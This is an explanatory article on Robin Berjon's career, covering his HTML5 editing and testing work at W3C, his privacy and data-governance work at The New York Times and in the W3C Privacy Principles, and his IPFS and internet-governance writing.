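# Robin Berjon: from W3C standards editor to internet governance writer

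## Career in outline and the work on HTML5 at W3C

Robin Berjon is a French-Australian technologist who lives in Brussels and works on the governance of digital technology. He came to the subject from engineering. In the early 2010s he was an editor of HTML5, the fifth major version of the language for writing web pages, at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership body that publishes web standards. He then ran data governance at The New York Times, where his work contributed to W3C's Privacy Principles. After that he joined Protocol Labs, the company behind the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), a set of protocols that identify data by its content instead of by the server that holds it. He now describes himself on his home page, *Robin Berjon*, as a "political technologist and entrepreneur".

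| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| Early years of the web | Founder and chief technology officer of Knowscape, a web agency |
| After Knowscape | Senior research scientist at Expway, working on a compact binary form of XML, a general-purpose data format |
| Around 2007 | Senior software architect at Joost, an internet television service |
| Up to 2012 | Independent consultant; clients included Samsung, Vodafone, Canon and Facebook |
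| 2012 | Elected member of W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) |
| September 2012 to at least September 2014 | W3C staff, technical editor for HTML5 |
| After W3C | science.ai, a start-up in scholarly publishing |
| Until 2022 | Vice-president of data governance, The New York Times |
| From 2022 | Standards and governance lead, Protocol Labs |
| Present | Deputy director of the IPFS Foundation; principal of Supramundane Agency, his consultancy; senior fellow at the Future of Technology Institute and the Public AI network |

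For the jobs before 2012 and for science.ai, only the order is certain, and it comes from Berjon's CV, *Robin Berjon*. Joost launched in 2007, so his job there dates from roughly that time. The year 2022 for his move to Protocol Labs comes from ATDb's *Robin Berjon*, an AI-drafted directory entry, and is best read as approximate. Tech Policy Press' *Robin Berjon* and re:publica's *Robin Berjon*, a conference biography, agree with his home page on most of his present roles and on his past post as vice-chair of W3C's board, but people usually supply such biographies themselves. His account of the W3C years can be compared with other people's emails, because W3C does much of its work on public mailing lists.

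### How a web standard comes about

W3C cannot make anyone obey a standard. A specification describes exactly what a browser should do with a given piece of code, but it matters only if browser makers follow it, so W3C's process checks that they do. A working group drafts the text and revises it in public until its features are final. Browsers are then tested on small pages, each with a known correct result. At least two independently built browsers must produce the correct result on each page before W3C publishes the document as a Recommendation, the final status of its standards. If two teams read the same text and their software behaves the same way, the text is probably clear enough for a third team to use.

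Two bodies were writing HTML, which complicated the work further. W3C had put its effort into XHTML, a stricter successor to HTML. In 2004, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up their own group, WHATWG, to extend the HTML that websites already used. W3C returned to HTML in 2007 and took WHATWG's draft as its starting point, but the two groups remained divided. WHATWG dropped version numbers in 2011 and now maintains HTML as a "living standard", a single document that its editors continually correct and extend. W3C still wanted a finished, numbered HTML5. Sender (2024), in *WPT*, a history of the browsers' shared test suite from the software firm Bocoup, attributes the split to a disagreement about the future of the web platform and to different working styles.

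### A short term on the TAG

Before W3C hired him to work on HTML, Berjon sat on the TAG, which looks after the overall design of the web. Under the TAG's early rules, W3C's member organisations elected five people, the Director appointed three more, and terms lasted two years (W3C, *W3C TAG Status*). W3C announced in January 2012 that its members had elected Berjon, listed as "unaffiliated" (W3C, 2012).

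W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) had a poor reputation among working developers. Caceres (2012), in *W3C TAG elections*, called it the "Ivory Tower of the old guard of the Web" and wrote that its obscure debates about web addresses had become the butt of jokes. Berjon seems to have shared some of this impatience, and he tried to change the rules for electing the group's members. Under the existing system, a member organisation that strongly preferred one candidate did best to vote only for that candidate, since every extra vote helped a rival. When organisations voted this way, the count did not record their second choices. Berjon (2012) raised the matter on the TAG's mailing list in April, and in October the TAG agreed to ask W3C's Advisory Board to review the procedure (Tennison, 2012, *Draft minutes of TAG F2F 7th October 2012*). The minutes mention proportional representation,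 but Berjon (2012) explained in December that he instead wanted members to rank all the candidates, using a feature already built into W3C's balloting software. He conceded that this would not end tactical voting, but said it would reduce it enough.

According to Caceres, Berjon also recruited him to stand in the December 2012 election, for which W3C (2012) listed nine candidates. Caceres won, as did three other critics of the old TAG whom he praised: Alex Russell of Google, Yehuda Katz of the jQuery Foundation and Anne van Kesteren, a long-standing specification writer.

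By then Berjon had left the TAG, though accounts differ on when. One has him resigning early in 2013, but the TAG's papers point to the autumn of 2012. In *TAG F2F agenda more or less complete*, the chair, Noah Mendelsohn (cited as Noah 2012), scheduled an item for the meeting of 7 to 9 October to reassign Berjon's tasks. He noted that Berjon "was responsible" for the group's privacy work, and counted four seats to fill at the coming election, although only three terms were due to end. When W3C (2013) announced the result on 10 January, it thanked those three departing members by name and listed the continuing ones. Berjon was in neither group, as one would expect if he had already left.

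The TAG's membership timeline, W3C's *From 2001 to present*, lists his term as 2012–2013 and that of Thompson, who was elected the same day, as 2012–2014. Van Kesteren's term is 2013–2014, a year shorter than Katz's, so he appears to have served out the rest of Berjon's. The timeline carries a warning that it may contain errors. Mendelsohn's October agenda lists Berjon among those sending regrets, as if he were still formally a member. He may have kept the title until the new members took over in early 2013, which would reconcile the dates.

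Berjon probably left the TAG because of his new job, though this is an inference. On 4 September 2012, a month before that meeting, Le Hegaret (2012) told the HTML working group that W3C had hired Berjon as technical editor. He had been an unaffiliated member, and was now an employee of the body that the TAG advises. Members could lose their seats by changing employers, as Caceres did the following spring, according to W3C's *The Upcoming TAG By-Election* (2013).

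### Editing HTML5

W3C appointed four HTML5 editors in July 2012: Travis Leithead, Erika Doyle Navara, Ted O'Connor and Silvia Pfeiffer. Berjon joined them in September and Steve Faulkner in February 2013, as an exchange in Leithead (2013) shows. Sender calls Berjon the lead editor. But Ian Hickson, who edited HTML for WHATWG, was still writing most of the text. In late 2012 Berjon told Lawson, in *Interview with Robin Berjon, HTML5 editor*, that everyone used essentially the same source document. WHATWG published it whole, with features at every stage of maturity, while W3C split it into several specifications and concentrated on the stable parts.

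His task was to get those stable parts finished. The plan followed a practice from software, where users can choose between a stable release and the latest nightly build. HTML 5.0 would be ready in 2014, while newer features went into drafts of HTML 5.1. Soon after he started, he told Creative Bloq in the interview *W3C's Robin Berjon on editing the HTML5 spec* that the job was half specification and half testing, and that he hoped for "less drama, more work". W3C published a feature-complete HTML5 and a first draft of 5.1 in December 2012, as Berkeley Lab's *January 2013 Update* (2013) reported. HTML5 became a Recommendation on 28 October 2014, as planned.

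### Snapshots against the living standard

Berjon thought the value of a finished version depended on who was reading it. He told Lawson that people who work on the specification every day find dated snapshots a nuisance. A company that builds the standard into a chip, and needs that chip to work with other companies' chips, wants a text that will not change. Test writers, smaller developers and others fall between these two groups, and a snapshot saves them from having to keep checking a document that is always changing.

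He also had a better argument, which was legal. Companies that take part in a W3C group promise to let anyone use their patents on the standard without paying royalties. As he explained to Creative Bloq, the promise takes effect only when a document reaches Recommendation.

WHATWG's editors replied that a snapshot starts to go out of date the day it appears. They constantly find mistakes and correct them in the living text, but those mistakes stay in the dated copy. A browser engineer who works from the official version may then implement an error that the editors fixed months ago. Browsers also add features one at a time rather than moving from one numbered version of HTML to the next, so a version number describes no actual browser. For browser makers, who ship new releases every few weeks, this argument is hard to answer, and Berjon did not really try to. He wanted both a living text and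 dated snapshots, and said the arrangement might "actually make everyone happy".

Lawson raised responsive images, the problem of sending a small picture to a phone and a large one to a desktop screen, as a case where the two documents could disagree. W3C was considering a new element for this, `<picture>`, and WHATWG was not. Berjon was not worried. He said that if two specifications differ about something browsers already do reliably, one of them is simply wrong, and it's hard to stay relevant while being wrong. That test is reasonable for existing features, but it is little help before any browser has the feature, which is when a disagreement does its damage. Under the published interview, Hickson objected that WHATWG had considered `<picture>` several times and had chosen something "technically better", the `srcset` attribute. Mat Marquis, who was collecting use cases for the developers'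 side, answered that the two proposals overlapped but did not solve the same set of problems. The outcome supported Marquis, since browsers implemented both and WHATWG's own HTML now includes both.

The dispute between the two bodies lasted until May 2019, when they signed an agreement. W3C gave up publishing its own versions of HTML and of the DOM, the model through which scripts read and change a page. It now contributes to WHATWG's text, the only remaining version, and endorses periodic review drafts of it as Recommendations. WHATWG won on the main question, but Berjon's legal argument held up rather well. The review drafts are dated snapshots, which WHATWG introduced in 2017, when it adopted its own patent policy, because lawyers need a fixed text to commit to.

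### "After 5"

With HTML5 almost done, Berjon (2014) wrote to the HTML working group on 16 September to ask what should come next. He wrote that W3C could hardly have done a better job of stopping web developers from contributing if it had set out to do so. *After 5*, the plan he linked to, proposed changing how HTML is made more than what is in it. The specification would be cut into as many pieces as necessary and put on the web with an index. The drafts would carry a licence that lets anyone copy and alter them, and developers would send changes back as they already did with open-source code. He thought developers who lived with the problems would do better on features such as date fields in web forms, which were "still painfully terrible" years after someone first proposed them.

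Berjon explains the reasoning most clearly in his essay *The Forks At Helm's Deep*. It begins with praise for WHATWG, where one editor has full responsibility for a document and the group can dismiss an editor who does badly. Berjon liked the simplicity of this, but worried that dismissal wouldn't work for a specification as large as HTML, which ran to 940 pages and 120,000 lines of source. If Hickson did an excellent job on nearly all of it but got one section badly wrong and refused to change it, nobody would remove him from the whole document over that section, so the bad section would stay. Berjon called the specification "too big to fail", a phrase borrowed from banking. He argued that splitting it into small pieces would make editors easier to replace. It would also give newcomers something small enough to learn on, which mattered because good editors were scarce.

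The second half of the remedy was forking, which means copying a text and developing it separately. Standards people tend to dread forks because browsers that follow different texts will behave differently. Berjon argued that browser makers are not so easily confused and would see two actively maintained versions of a section as a sign that it was not ready to ship. Forking would also require dissenters to do more work the more they disagreed, whereas on a mailing list the person who complains longest tends to win because everyone else is tired. The weak point is the assumption that a browser maker will wait, since one with a large market share can ship the version it prefers without resolving the disagreement.

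Van Kesteren complained, more practically, that people at W3C had talked for years about splitting HTML into modules and then done nothing. He said the real examples were separate specifications such as Fetch, URL, Encoding and the DOM. Berjon (2014) agreed about the examples and replied that he had been using them as proof that HTML could be split. He added that the only meaningful investment he knew of was "starting pretty much now".

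Parts of the plan were carried out, mostly by other people. In 2015 WHATWG moved its HTML source to GitHub, a site for sharing and editing code, and outsiders now propose changes there much as "After 5" described. It is unclear whether the proposal influenced that move. HTML was not split up as the plan intended. It is still one very large document with some separate specifications around it, most of which existed before he wrote the proposal. The idea of forking as the normal way to disagree was the least successful part, since the 2019 agreement ended the largest fork.

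### Web Platform Tests

The testing half of Berjon's job has lasted better. Web Platform Tests is the shared suite that browser makers use to check that their browsers follow web standards in the same way. Berjon told Lawson in late 2012 that HTML had over 11,000 tests and would need well over 20,000. By December 2024, Sender counted 56,552 tests containing 1.8 million subtests. The figures are not quite comparable, because the first covers only HTML and the second also covers the rest of the web platform, but the suite has grown. Before the project, many working groups wrote a handful of tests, ran them once to prove that two implementations existed, and never used them again; the whole of SVG 1.1, a graphics format, had about 200. Now the suite runs every few hours. When an engineer at a browser company writes a new test for the company's own browser, the test is added to the shared suite,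 and competitors get it from there.

Berjon's CV says that he founded the project, but Sender's history also credits others. The suite grew out of an earlier one for HTML, which Sam Sneddon, James Graham, Kris Krueger and Berjon maintained together. Graham, then at the browser company Opera, wrote the software that the tests run on. Developers rarely tested their sites in a browser as small as Opera's, so the company had a commercial reason to help make all browsers behave alike. Berjon had a deadline to show that HTML5 worked in more than one browser, and the existing tests were scattered across working groups, in different formats and storage systems. Some had no licence, and some had tools that no longer ran. He and Mike Smith of W3C began to gather the tests and convert them to Graham's format.

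Some W3C members also hoped that open testing would move power from browser companies towards web developers. Engineers at Adobe had started Test The Web Forward, a series of public events where anyone could learn to write tests. Berjon went to the one in Paris and came back delighted. The members' hope came only partly true, since staff of the browser companies and a few specialist firms now maintain the suite.

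In 2013 the contributors merged in other groups' tests and gave the project its present name. Tobie Langel, on loan to W3C from Facebook, became testing lead and drew up the plan and cost estimates. W3C's *The web-platform-tests Project* (2017) begins with Langel and credits Graham with bringing the infrastructure together and Sneddon with moving over the tests for CSS, the page-layout language. It doesn't mention Berjon, but it deals mainly with the years after 2013, so the omission proves little about his role at the start.

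"Co-founder" would fit the evidence better than "founder". Bocoup has earned money from the project since 2017, but that gives it no obvious reason to slant its account of 2010 to 2013. Berjon appears to be content with that account. His May 2025 slides, *Web Platform Tests* (Berjon, 2025), are subtitled "How we made the web interoperable" and refer the reader to Bocoup's page for the history. They also claim over two million tests, which makes sense only if the figure counts what Sender calls subtests. In January 2019 the active contributors set up a core team of eight to run the project, which included Sneddon, Graham and Smith but not Berjon.

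## Privacy at The New York Times and in web standards

Berjon joined The New York Times around 2017 and left in September 2022. As executive director of data governance, he started the company's programme for deciding what data it could collect about readers, who could have it and for what purpose. He also ran its preparations for the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. He then became vice-president of data governance. His CV lists, under that post, a team to handle the GDPR and its Californian counterpart, the CCPA, a company-wide privacy strategy, a policy on the ethics of algorithms, and work in standards groups to reform online advertising.

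### The case against relying on consent

In *Pushing Back Against Privacy Infringement On The Web* (2021), Berjon told web developers a story about a bookshop to explain his approach to privacy. The staff can see which shelf a customer is browsing, and nobody minds. A few security cameras, there only to catch thieves, record to a closed circuit and keep the footage for 24 hours. Then the customer notices smaller cameras that film which books people pick up and send the video to outside companies, which recognise the same face from shop to shop. The owner says that the customer agreed to this by pushing the door open.

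Berjon would accept only the security cameras. He proposed the "Vegas Rule" as a default for most websites: what happens on the site stays on the site, which includes contractors that work only for that site. He drew on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that privacy depends on context. For example, people tell a doctor things they would not want repeated to their employer.

The story also shows the camera companies' power over the shop. The bookseller dislikes these companies, which use the shop's data to compete with it for book sales, but a shop that refuses them disappears from their maps. The customer's consent at the door means very little if even the shop can't refuse.

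If a reader visits a hundred websites in a month and spends thirty seconds refusing each one's consent banner, the refusals take fifty minutes, and thirty seconds is too short to read the list of companies behind a banner. The reader has to start again on a second device or after clearing the browser's stored data, while the sites ask automatically, with almost no effort. If the reader could instead set one preference in the browser, and the law required sites to respect it, the browser would automatically send the refusal with every page request, including requests to new sites. However, a blanket refusal also covers sites for which the reader might have made an exception, an objection that advertising interests later raised against Berjon.

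### What The Times changed

The Times made its first large change in Europe when the GDPR took effect. It stopped selling advertising space on its European pages through open exchanges, the automated auctions in which many companies receive data about each visitor. It then stopped choosing advertisements there by readers' past browsing, known as behavioural targeting, and relied on the subject of the page and the reader's location instead, as Digiday's *After GDPR, The New York Times cut off ad exchanges in Europe* reported.

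In April 2019 the opinion section of The New York Times launched the Privacy Project, a months-long series on surveillance and data collection. The same day, the bookmarking service Pinboard pointed out that the series' home page was "stuffed to the gills with third-party tracking scripts", a remark that Dissent (2019) quoted on a privacy blog in *New York Times series*. Three days later the paper's publisher addressed its own practices in *How the Times Thinks About Your Data* (Sulzberger, 2019), writing about stronger privacy protections and a reduction in the data that the company shared with social media firms.

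By his own account, Berjon's work with the marketing team helped The Times cut the data it shared with third-party controllers by more than 90 per cent by 2021. These controllers are outside companies that decide for themselves how to use the data, unlike suppliers that only follow the site's instructions. The company also announced that from 2021 it would stop using third-party data to target advertisements. Instead, it offered advertisers 45 groups of readers built from its own data and covering age, income, line of business, marital status and interests, as Axios reported in *New York Times phasing out all 3rd-party advertising data* (2020). These practices are compatible with the Vegas Rule, which limits where data may go but does little to restrict how closely a site may profile its own readers.

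### What happened to the advertising money

Jean-Christophe Demarta, who ran advertising for the international edition, told Digiday that digital advertising revenue in Europe had grown significantly since May 2018. He gave no figures, and he had a commercial interest in reporting growth.

It is hard to tell from the company-wide accounts how the privacy changes affected advertising revenue. The Times reported flat digital advertising revenue for 2019 in its *2019 Annual Report* (2020). Total advertising revenue fell by $138 million in 2020, during the pandemic, according to The New York Times' *2020 Annual Report* (2021). In 2021, the first year without third-party data, it rose 26.8 per cent to about €440 million, according to La Nación's *The New York Times duplica beneficios en 2021, hasta 194 millones*. It was still roughly 6 per cent below its 2019 level. These totals include print,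 and Poynter (2022) describes the 2021 rise as a recovery from the pandemic, which had hit the paper's entertainment and luxury advertisers especially hard. Swings of that size could easily hide an effect of the privacy changes in either direction.

Surveys of other publishers are also inconclusive. In a February 2019 poll of 103 publishing executives, 25 per cent said their revenue from automated advertising had risen since the GDPR, 17 per cent said it had fallen and 58 per cent saw no change (Digiday's *GDPR has not reduced programmatic ad revenues for European publishers*). In an earlier poll, a third reported losses (Digiday's *GDPR has reduced programmatic revenues for a third of European publishers*). Both polls measured reactions to a law, and many of the publishers had kept behavioural targeting for readers who consented.

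The Times, a very large subscription publisher, stopped using outside data and stayed profitable, but its experience does not show what a free local news site would lose by doing the same. Allison Murphy, the executive in charge of the change, told Axios that it worked only because The Times had six million subscribers and millions more registered users, and that local publishers lacked the resources to copy it. The company has since become even less typical of publishers, with 13.76 million subscribers in November 2026 (Owen (2026), in *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*).

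### Global Privacy Control

The single browser signal in the example exists and is called Global Privacy Control. A group that included The Times, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the search company DuckDuckGo launched it in October 2020 to replace Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal. No law made sites obey Do Not Track, and most ignored it, so the group designed the new signal to count as a legal opt-out under the CCPA. Berjon was one of several editors of the early specification. W3C's Privacy Working Group later took it over and opened the patent review of its draft in November 2024. W3C's *First Public Working Draft* describes the signal as a request not to sell or share a person's data with third parties, and the group leaves enforcement to the law.

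Its legal force therefore depends on where the reader lives. California requires businesses to honour it, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid the state $1.2 million to settle a case that was partly about its failure to do so. Colorado and several other states have similar rules. From January 2027, another Californian law will require browsers to offer an opt-out setting of this kind. No EU law yet requires sites to honour the signal, although the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal provides for automated privacy signals.

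The signal suits a publisher like The Times because it restricts sharing data with other companies but lets a site profile its own readers, which The Times was doing on a large scale by then. Berjon told developers that privacy was also "a sound business strategy", because outside companies use a site's audience data to compete with it.

### The Privacy Principles

The TAG, the W3C group on which Berjon had briefly sat, convened a task force to agree on what privacy on the web should mean. Its twelve members began meeting weekly in the summer of 2021. W3C's *Privacy Principles for the Web* lists members from Google, Apple, Samsung, Brave and DuckDuckGo. Don Marti of CafeMedia, which manages advertising for smaller publishers, was also a member. Berjon and Jeffrey Yasskin of Google edited the text and published a first draft, *Privacy Principles* (Berjon and Yasskin, 2022), on 12 May 2022.

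The final version, *Privacy Principles* (Berjon and Yasskin, 2025), bases its definition of privacy on context. A context is a setting that people understand as distinct from others, and each has its own principles about how information may move. A use of data is appropriate if it follows the principles of its context and inappropriate otherwise. For example, people who run into their therapist at a party expect the therapist to talk about something other than their therapy, and perhaps to pretend not to know them. A company that moves data between two of its own services can violate privacy as much as if it had given the data to a stranger. The definition also covers information that flows towards people, such as harassment or interruptions.

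This leaves open who decides the principles for a given context, which is most of the difficulty on the web. Berjon and Yasskin answer that groups and institutions should often decide, because individual consent cannot stop a website from inferring what a person has withheld. Suppose a woman tells a website only that she belongs to a certain cycling club. If enough other members give the site their ages, incomes and health records, it can make a good guess at hers, even though she refused to share them. Governments, standards bodies, trade unions and civil society groups might legitimately set rules or defaults, depending on the data. The editors concede that such bodies need careful design and are "not a panacea".

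They use the term "privacy labour" for the work that consent systems push onto individuals, and they want user agents, above all browsers, to take over much of it. A user agent owes its user four duties:

- **Protection:** it limits how much data sites collect and how long anyone keeps it, in addition to keeping the data secure.
- **Discretion:** it takes care over how and to whom it discloses personal data.
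- **Honesty:** it tells users what they need to know, when they can make use of it, and does not bury it in legal notices.
- **Loyalty:** it puts the user's interests first, even against those of the company that made it.

A browser should even stop a person from consenting to permanent monitoring, which is very different from treating consent as the foundation of privacy.

### Three years of objections

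W3C's *Privacy Principles publication history* lists twelve published versions before the text became a W3C Statement on 15 May 2025. A Statement is a document that W3C has formally reviewed and endorsed but does not intend as a technical standard, so browsers cannot be tested for conformance to it. However, W3C reviewers use the principles to judge new web features.

Criticism began within weeks of the first draft. MOW, which campaigns against the power of the large platforms over online advertising, complained in its *Commentary on the draft W3C Privacy Principles* (2022) of "unsubstantiated positions from large publishers and internet gatekeepers". The charge was easy to make because the draft had editors from The Times and Google.

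Members of W3C can go further and lodge a formal objection. W3C's staff, known as the Team, first look for a compromise. If they fail, a Council hears the case and either overrules the objection or cancels the decision. W3C published one such objection, from December 2023, without naming the member. The member argued that businesses should compete on privacy, as WhatsApp and Signal had done to attract users, and that a body made up of competitors should not set a common level. It said lawmakers and regulators should deal with abuses. It also warned that if the two dominant browser makers adopted the same principles, the little competition between them might vanish.

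When W3C asked its members to endorse the text in September 2024, another objector sent a much longer list of complaints (W3C). This member wrote that advertising that uses personal data pays for most free content, so it was misleading to call billing advertisers "ancillary" to what the user wants. If browsers stopped sites from recognising returning visitors, publishers could no longer offer a few free articles before asking for a subscription. (The Times had built its own subscription business on that method.) The member also argued that a global opt-out would deprive people of the chance to consent case by case in return for something they value, and that W3C was straying into the work of legislators by discussing collective decision-making bodies and the alignment of legal regimes.

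The Team and the task force negotiated over specific edits. In November 2024, Lafon (2024) reported for the Team that two remained in dispute. The task force had accepted one, about publishers' dependence on data, but later reversed its decision. It had never accepted the other, which would have removed the description of advertiser billing as ancillary. According to Lafon, the disagreement arose because the objector saw advertising based on personal data as the only way to fund the web, while the task force allowed for other ways.

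Six months later W3C recorded this objection as resolved by consensus. The final text still classes billing advertisers as ancillary, but it says that charging them can indirectly benefit a site's users by keeping the site in business, which is a modest concession to the objector's main point.

The Council overruled two other objections. One, also from September 2024, referred back to the competition argument and asked for more technical rigour and for "legislative suggestions" (Le Hégaret (2025)). Lafon had advised against it because an earlier Council decision had dealt with part of it and proposals for legislation were outside the document's scope. W3C could hardly have satisfied both this request for legislative suggestions and the complaint that the text was already too close to lawmaking. The second objection, from April 2025, responded to the revised text. Its author argued that the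 principles treated all data as personal and under the visitor's control, that site owners need some of it to protect themselves from fraud, and that nobody has a right to "other people's online property" (W3C).

### Can a browser be loyal?

Several objectors complained that, under the principles, browsers should protect people, yet the companies that make the main browsers have commercial interests of their own, including in advertising. The duty of loyalty is meant to address this conflict. Berjon had set out the idea in a 2021 paper, "The Fiduciary Duties of User Agents". A fiduciary is someone legally obliged to put another person's interests first. A lawyer, for example, must tell a client to settle even when a long trial would earn the lawyer more. According to Cory Doctorow's 2024 Pluralistic essay *The disenshittified internet starts with loyal "user agents"*, Berjon considered making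 this a legal duty for user agents, partly because Europe had enforced the GDPR so poorly. The Privacy Principles include the duties but not the legal penalty for breaking them.

Legal scholars have argued for years over a related proposal to make companies that hold personal data "information fiduciaries". Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, identifies two main objections, that company law requires directors to put shareholders first and that large technology firms are too self-interested to be loyal in practice. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, adds that the proposal never took hold in law because digital platforms lack the defined purpose and real delegation that fiduciary relationships require. That criticism applies less to browsers, since a person does send a browser to fetch a page, but the objection about self-interest applies fully.

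Browsers earn most of their money by selling the position of default search engine. Berjon's *Putting the agent in user agent* notes that Google paid Apple at least $18 billion a year for that position in Safari, while the browser cost perhaps $1 billion to make, a figure he called a deliberate overestimate. That much money gives a company a strong reason to choose the default that pays best, whether or not it serves the user.

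The duties have nevertheless survived at W3C. In October 2026 the TAG published *User Agents* (Capadisli, 2026), a note devoted to them that credits the Privacy Principles for their first version. It keeps protection, honesty and loyalty, drops discretion as a separate duty, and extends the rest to voice assistants and to generative AI systems that browse or act for a person. It also specifies that a browser fails its duty of protection if it sends a shared identifying cookie to content embedded in unrelated sites. In 2021 Berjon had been hopeful about this issue because Google had promised to end such cookies in Chrome. Google abandoned the plan in 2025, and W3C cannot make it reconsider.

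## IPFS and the governance of internet infrastructure

Berjon joined Protocol Labs in the autumn of 2022 as governance and standards lead, moving from work on what websites do with data to work on how computers find it. His CV also lists him as IPFS ecosystem lead there. At almost the same time, W3C's members elected him to its first board of directors. Both jobs raised the question of who should make the rules for systems that everybody uses and no government runs, and he wrote a series of essays about it over the next two years.

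### Naming data by its content

A web address identifies the server that holds a page. If the server's owner moves the page, the link breaks, and if the owner edits it, the same address returns different content. IPFS, which Juan Benet of Protocol Labs introduced in 2014, instead identifies each file by a hash, a short string that can be computed from a file of any length. A program requests a file by its hash, and any computer that holds a copy can supply it, as IEEE's *InterPlanetary File System* explains. The same file always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches it.

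Suppose a file contains only the text "hello world", the example used in *elixir-dasl*, a code library for this kind of addressing. The publisher runs the file through a standard hash function, SHA-256. The resulting hash, with a short prefix that records the type of data and the function used, becomes the file's name, or content identifier. A reader who has the name downloads the file from whichever computer responds first, and the reader's software hashes it. If the new hash matches the one in the name, the file is the right one. If someone changes the first letter to a capital along the way, the hash is completely different and the software rejects the file.

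| Contents of the file | First 16 of the 64 characters of its hash |
|---|---|
| hello world | b94d27b9934d3e08 |
| Hello world | 64ec88ca00b268e5 |

The reader therefore doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the copy. A publisher can change hosting companies without breaking any links, and a library can keep a page available under its original name after the author's server has gone. Berjon also saw a political advantage, writing in *The Internet Transition* that when people depend on one server, the best government they can hope for is a benevolent dictatorship, because the server's owner can always change the rules.

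Hash links leave much unsolved. AT Protocol's *Data Model*, part of the technical documentation behind the social network Bluesky, notes that a hash link contains no location, so some other system has to find a copy. If nobody has kept one, the link can't retrieve the file, and keeping copies costs money. Editing a file also changes its hash, so anyone who wants the latest version needs a pointer to it. Whoever controls that pointer has some of the power the server used to have.

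A hash also doesn't determine who decides how the protocol should change. In his working notes, Berjon wrote that IPFS was "too closely tied to Protocol Labs" and proposed an independent steward, which would start under provisional rules and become more community-led over time. In another note, he sketched a nominating committee of everyone who had contributed during the previous calendar year. He also wrote that when the company that started a project pays for a centralised shortcut, users have no reason to start paying and the company has to keep the shortcut running, which results in "cosplay decentralization". The IPFS Foundation now exists, with Berjon as its deputy director, but it also needs funding.

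He also edited the IPFS Principles, a short document on what software must do to count as IPFS. The software has to use content identifiers and check that the data it receives matches them, but it may transfer the data by any method. Very different projects can therefore count as IPFS, and two of them may have no transfer method in common.

### DASL and its millions of users

The formats had too many options as well. IPFS identifiers can use many hash functions, data types and ways of writing the result as text, and a program must support them all to read every identifier. Berjon's draft of *Data-Addressed Structures and Links (DASL)* calls this the "curse of optionality". Some projects had avoided the formats because they were too complex, and others had adopted only a strict subset. DASL defines one shared subset so that those projects can use the same code. Existing IPFS software can read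 DASL data without modification.

Options cause more problems here than in most formats, because any difference in the bytes changes the hash. If two programs store the same record, but one puts the author's name before the date and the other puts it after, the record ends up with two hashes and therefore two names. DASL's data format, DRISL, therefore allows only one way of writing a given record. The AT Protocol is stricter and bans numbers with decimal points, because computers do not always write them back exactly as they read them. It accepts only one version of the identifier, one hash function and two types of data.

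In *Employee of the Month*, Berjon describes DASL as a toolbox that "supports millions of users". Those users almost certainly come through the AT Protocol. Cole (2025), in *Hypha ♥️ DASL*, announcing a code library that the Hypha co-operative wrote for DASL, also attributes its potential reach of millions to Bluesky's use of the specifications. The AT Protocol's documentation is a little more reserved, stating that the protocol's data model "aligns with DASL" and that developers can use DASL's tools. Bluesky's engineers had cut down the IPFS formats for their own purposes before DASL appeared, so DASL partly documented existing practice. The figure is a fair count of people whose posts use compatible formats, including any who join through Eurosky, a European project built on the same protocol, but it would be misleading as a measure of how many people DASL itself had attracted.

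The work is still useful because other projects can now reuse what Bluesky had worked out for itself. In the conference talk *DASL Your Protocols!*, Berjon said that by early 2026 DASL had implementations in several programming languages and some of it appeared in a draft at the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols.

### How companies came to govern

*The Internet Transition*, from January 2023, begins with biology. Single cells could form complex organisms only once they had ways to cooperate and restrain cheats, and Berjon suggests that human society is going through a comparable change. He is cautious about the comparison, and his argument doesn't depend on it. The argument rests on what he calls institutional capacity, roughly a society's ability to solve problems together. The internet has made the world more complicated, so societies need more of this capacity, but it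 has also damaged some of the institutions that provided it. For example, in a town where everyone sees the same doctor, people who know nothing about vaccines may still agree with the experts because their doctor does, but online communities have no shared doctor. Courts and parliaments also have trouble because their authority stops at a border.

By September 2024 Berjon could explain more precisely what had gone wrong. *The Infrastructure Shock* argues that digital services spread too quickly for public institutions to develop around them. Berjon gives the example of a city water plant, where someone checks plates of bacteria every day of the year for signs that the drinking water is unsafe. A law on clean water would achieve little without that person. Water, roads and electricity spread slowly enough for such routines to develop, but the internet lets anyone launch a new service without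 asking the network's operators. When Berjon started in the 1990s, a webmaster could run the email, the web server and much else alone. Within thirty years people had come to depend on search engines, maps, app stores, chat and social networks. No public institution looked after these services, so the companies that owned them took on the job. Berjon calls the largest of these companies "supranational governance bodies that happen to also own some computers".

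Public institutions had fallen behind private infrastructure long before the internet, which weakens Berjon's claim that the digital case is new. American railway companies set their own rates for about half a century before Congress created a federal commission to regulate them in 1887. The railway example also suggests, however, that institutions can catch up.

In "We Need To Rewild The Internet" (Noema, April 2024), Berjon and the writer Maria Farrell argued that concentrated control also makes the internet fragile. They compared it to German forests planted with a single species in neat rows, which produced excellent timber at first and then sickened. Noema's page for Berjon calls today's internet an "extractive and fragile monoculture". A forest recovers when many species return, and on this view the internet needs many providers more than it needs better behaviour from a few.

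In *The Public Interest Internet*, a long essay from the same year, Berjon argued that standards bodies such as W3C were too weak to be the institutions he found missing. A voluntary standard restrains a company only if customers can leave for a competitor that follows it. In April 2024 Google had 91 per cent of the search market and was paying every browser with more than 1 per cent of users except Microsoft's Edge. Edge runs on an engine that Google dominates. Berjon concluded that web standards were "voluntary for Google, a little bit for Apple and Microsoft", and that everyone else mostly had to live with them. W3C's rule that two independent browsers must pass each test also depends on independent browsers existing.

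Berjon proposed a separate international institution for each kind of infrastructure, such as search, browsers, advertising and social media. He noted that more than half of the 90,000 governments in the United States do a single job, such as supplying water or putting out fires. Each institution would set standards, settle disputes, raise a levy and exclude companies that broke the rules, though as rarely as possible. Other bodies would review the institutions' decisions for privacy, accessibility and security, as W3C's specialist groups already do for web standards.

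The plan is most concrete for browsers. Berjon would replace the private deals over default search engines, together worth $20 billion to $50 billion a year, with a public levy that supports browsers and the web. To enforce the levy, he would use the screen where the owner of a new phone picks a browser or search engine. Only companies that paid the levy and followed the rules would appear there. A regulator in one large jurisdiction could put the institution in charge of the screen, and the institution could require companies to follow its rules worldwide.

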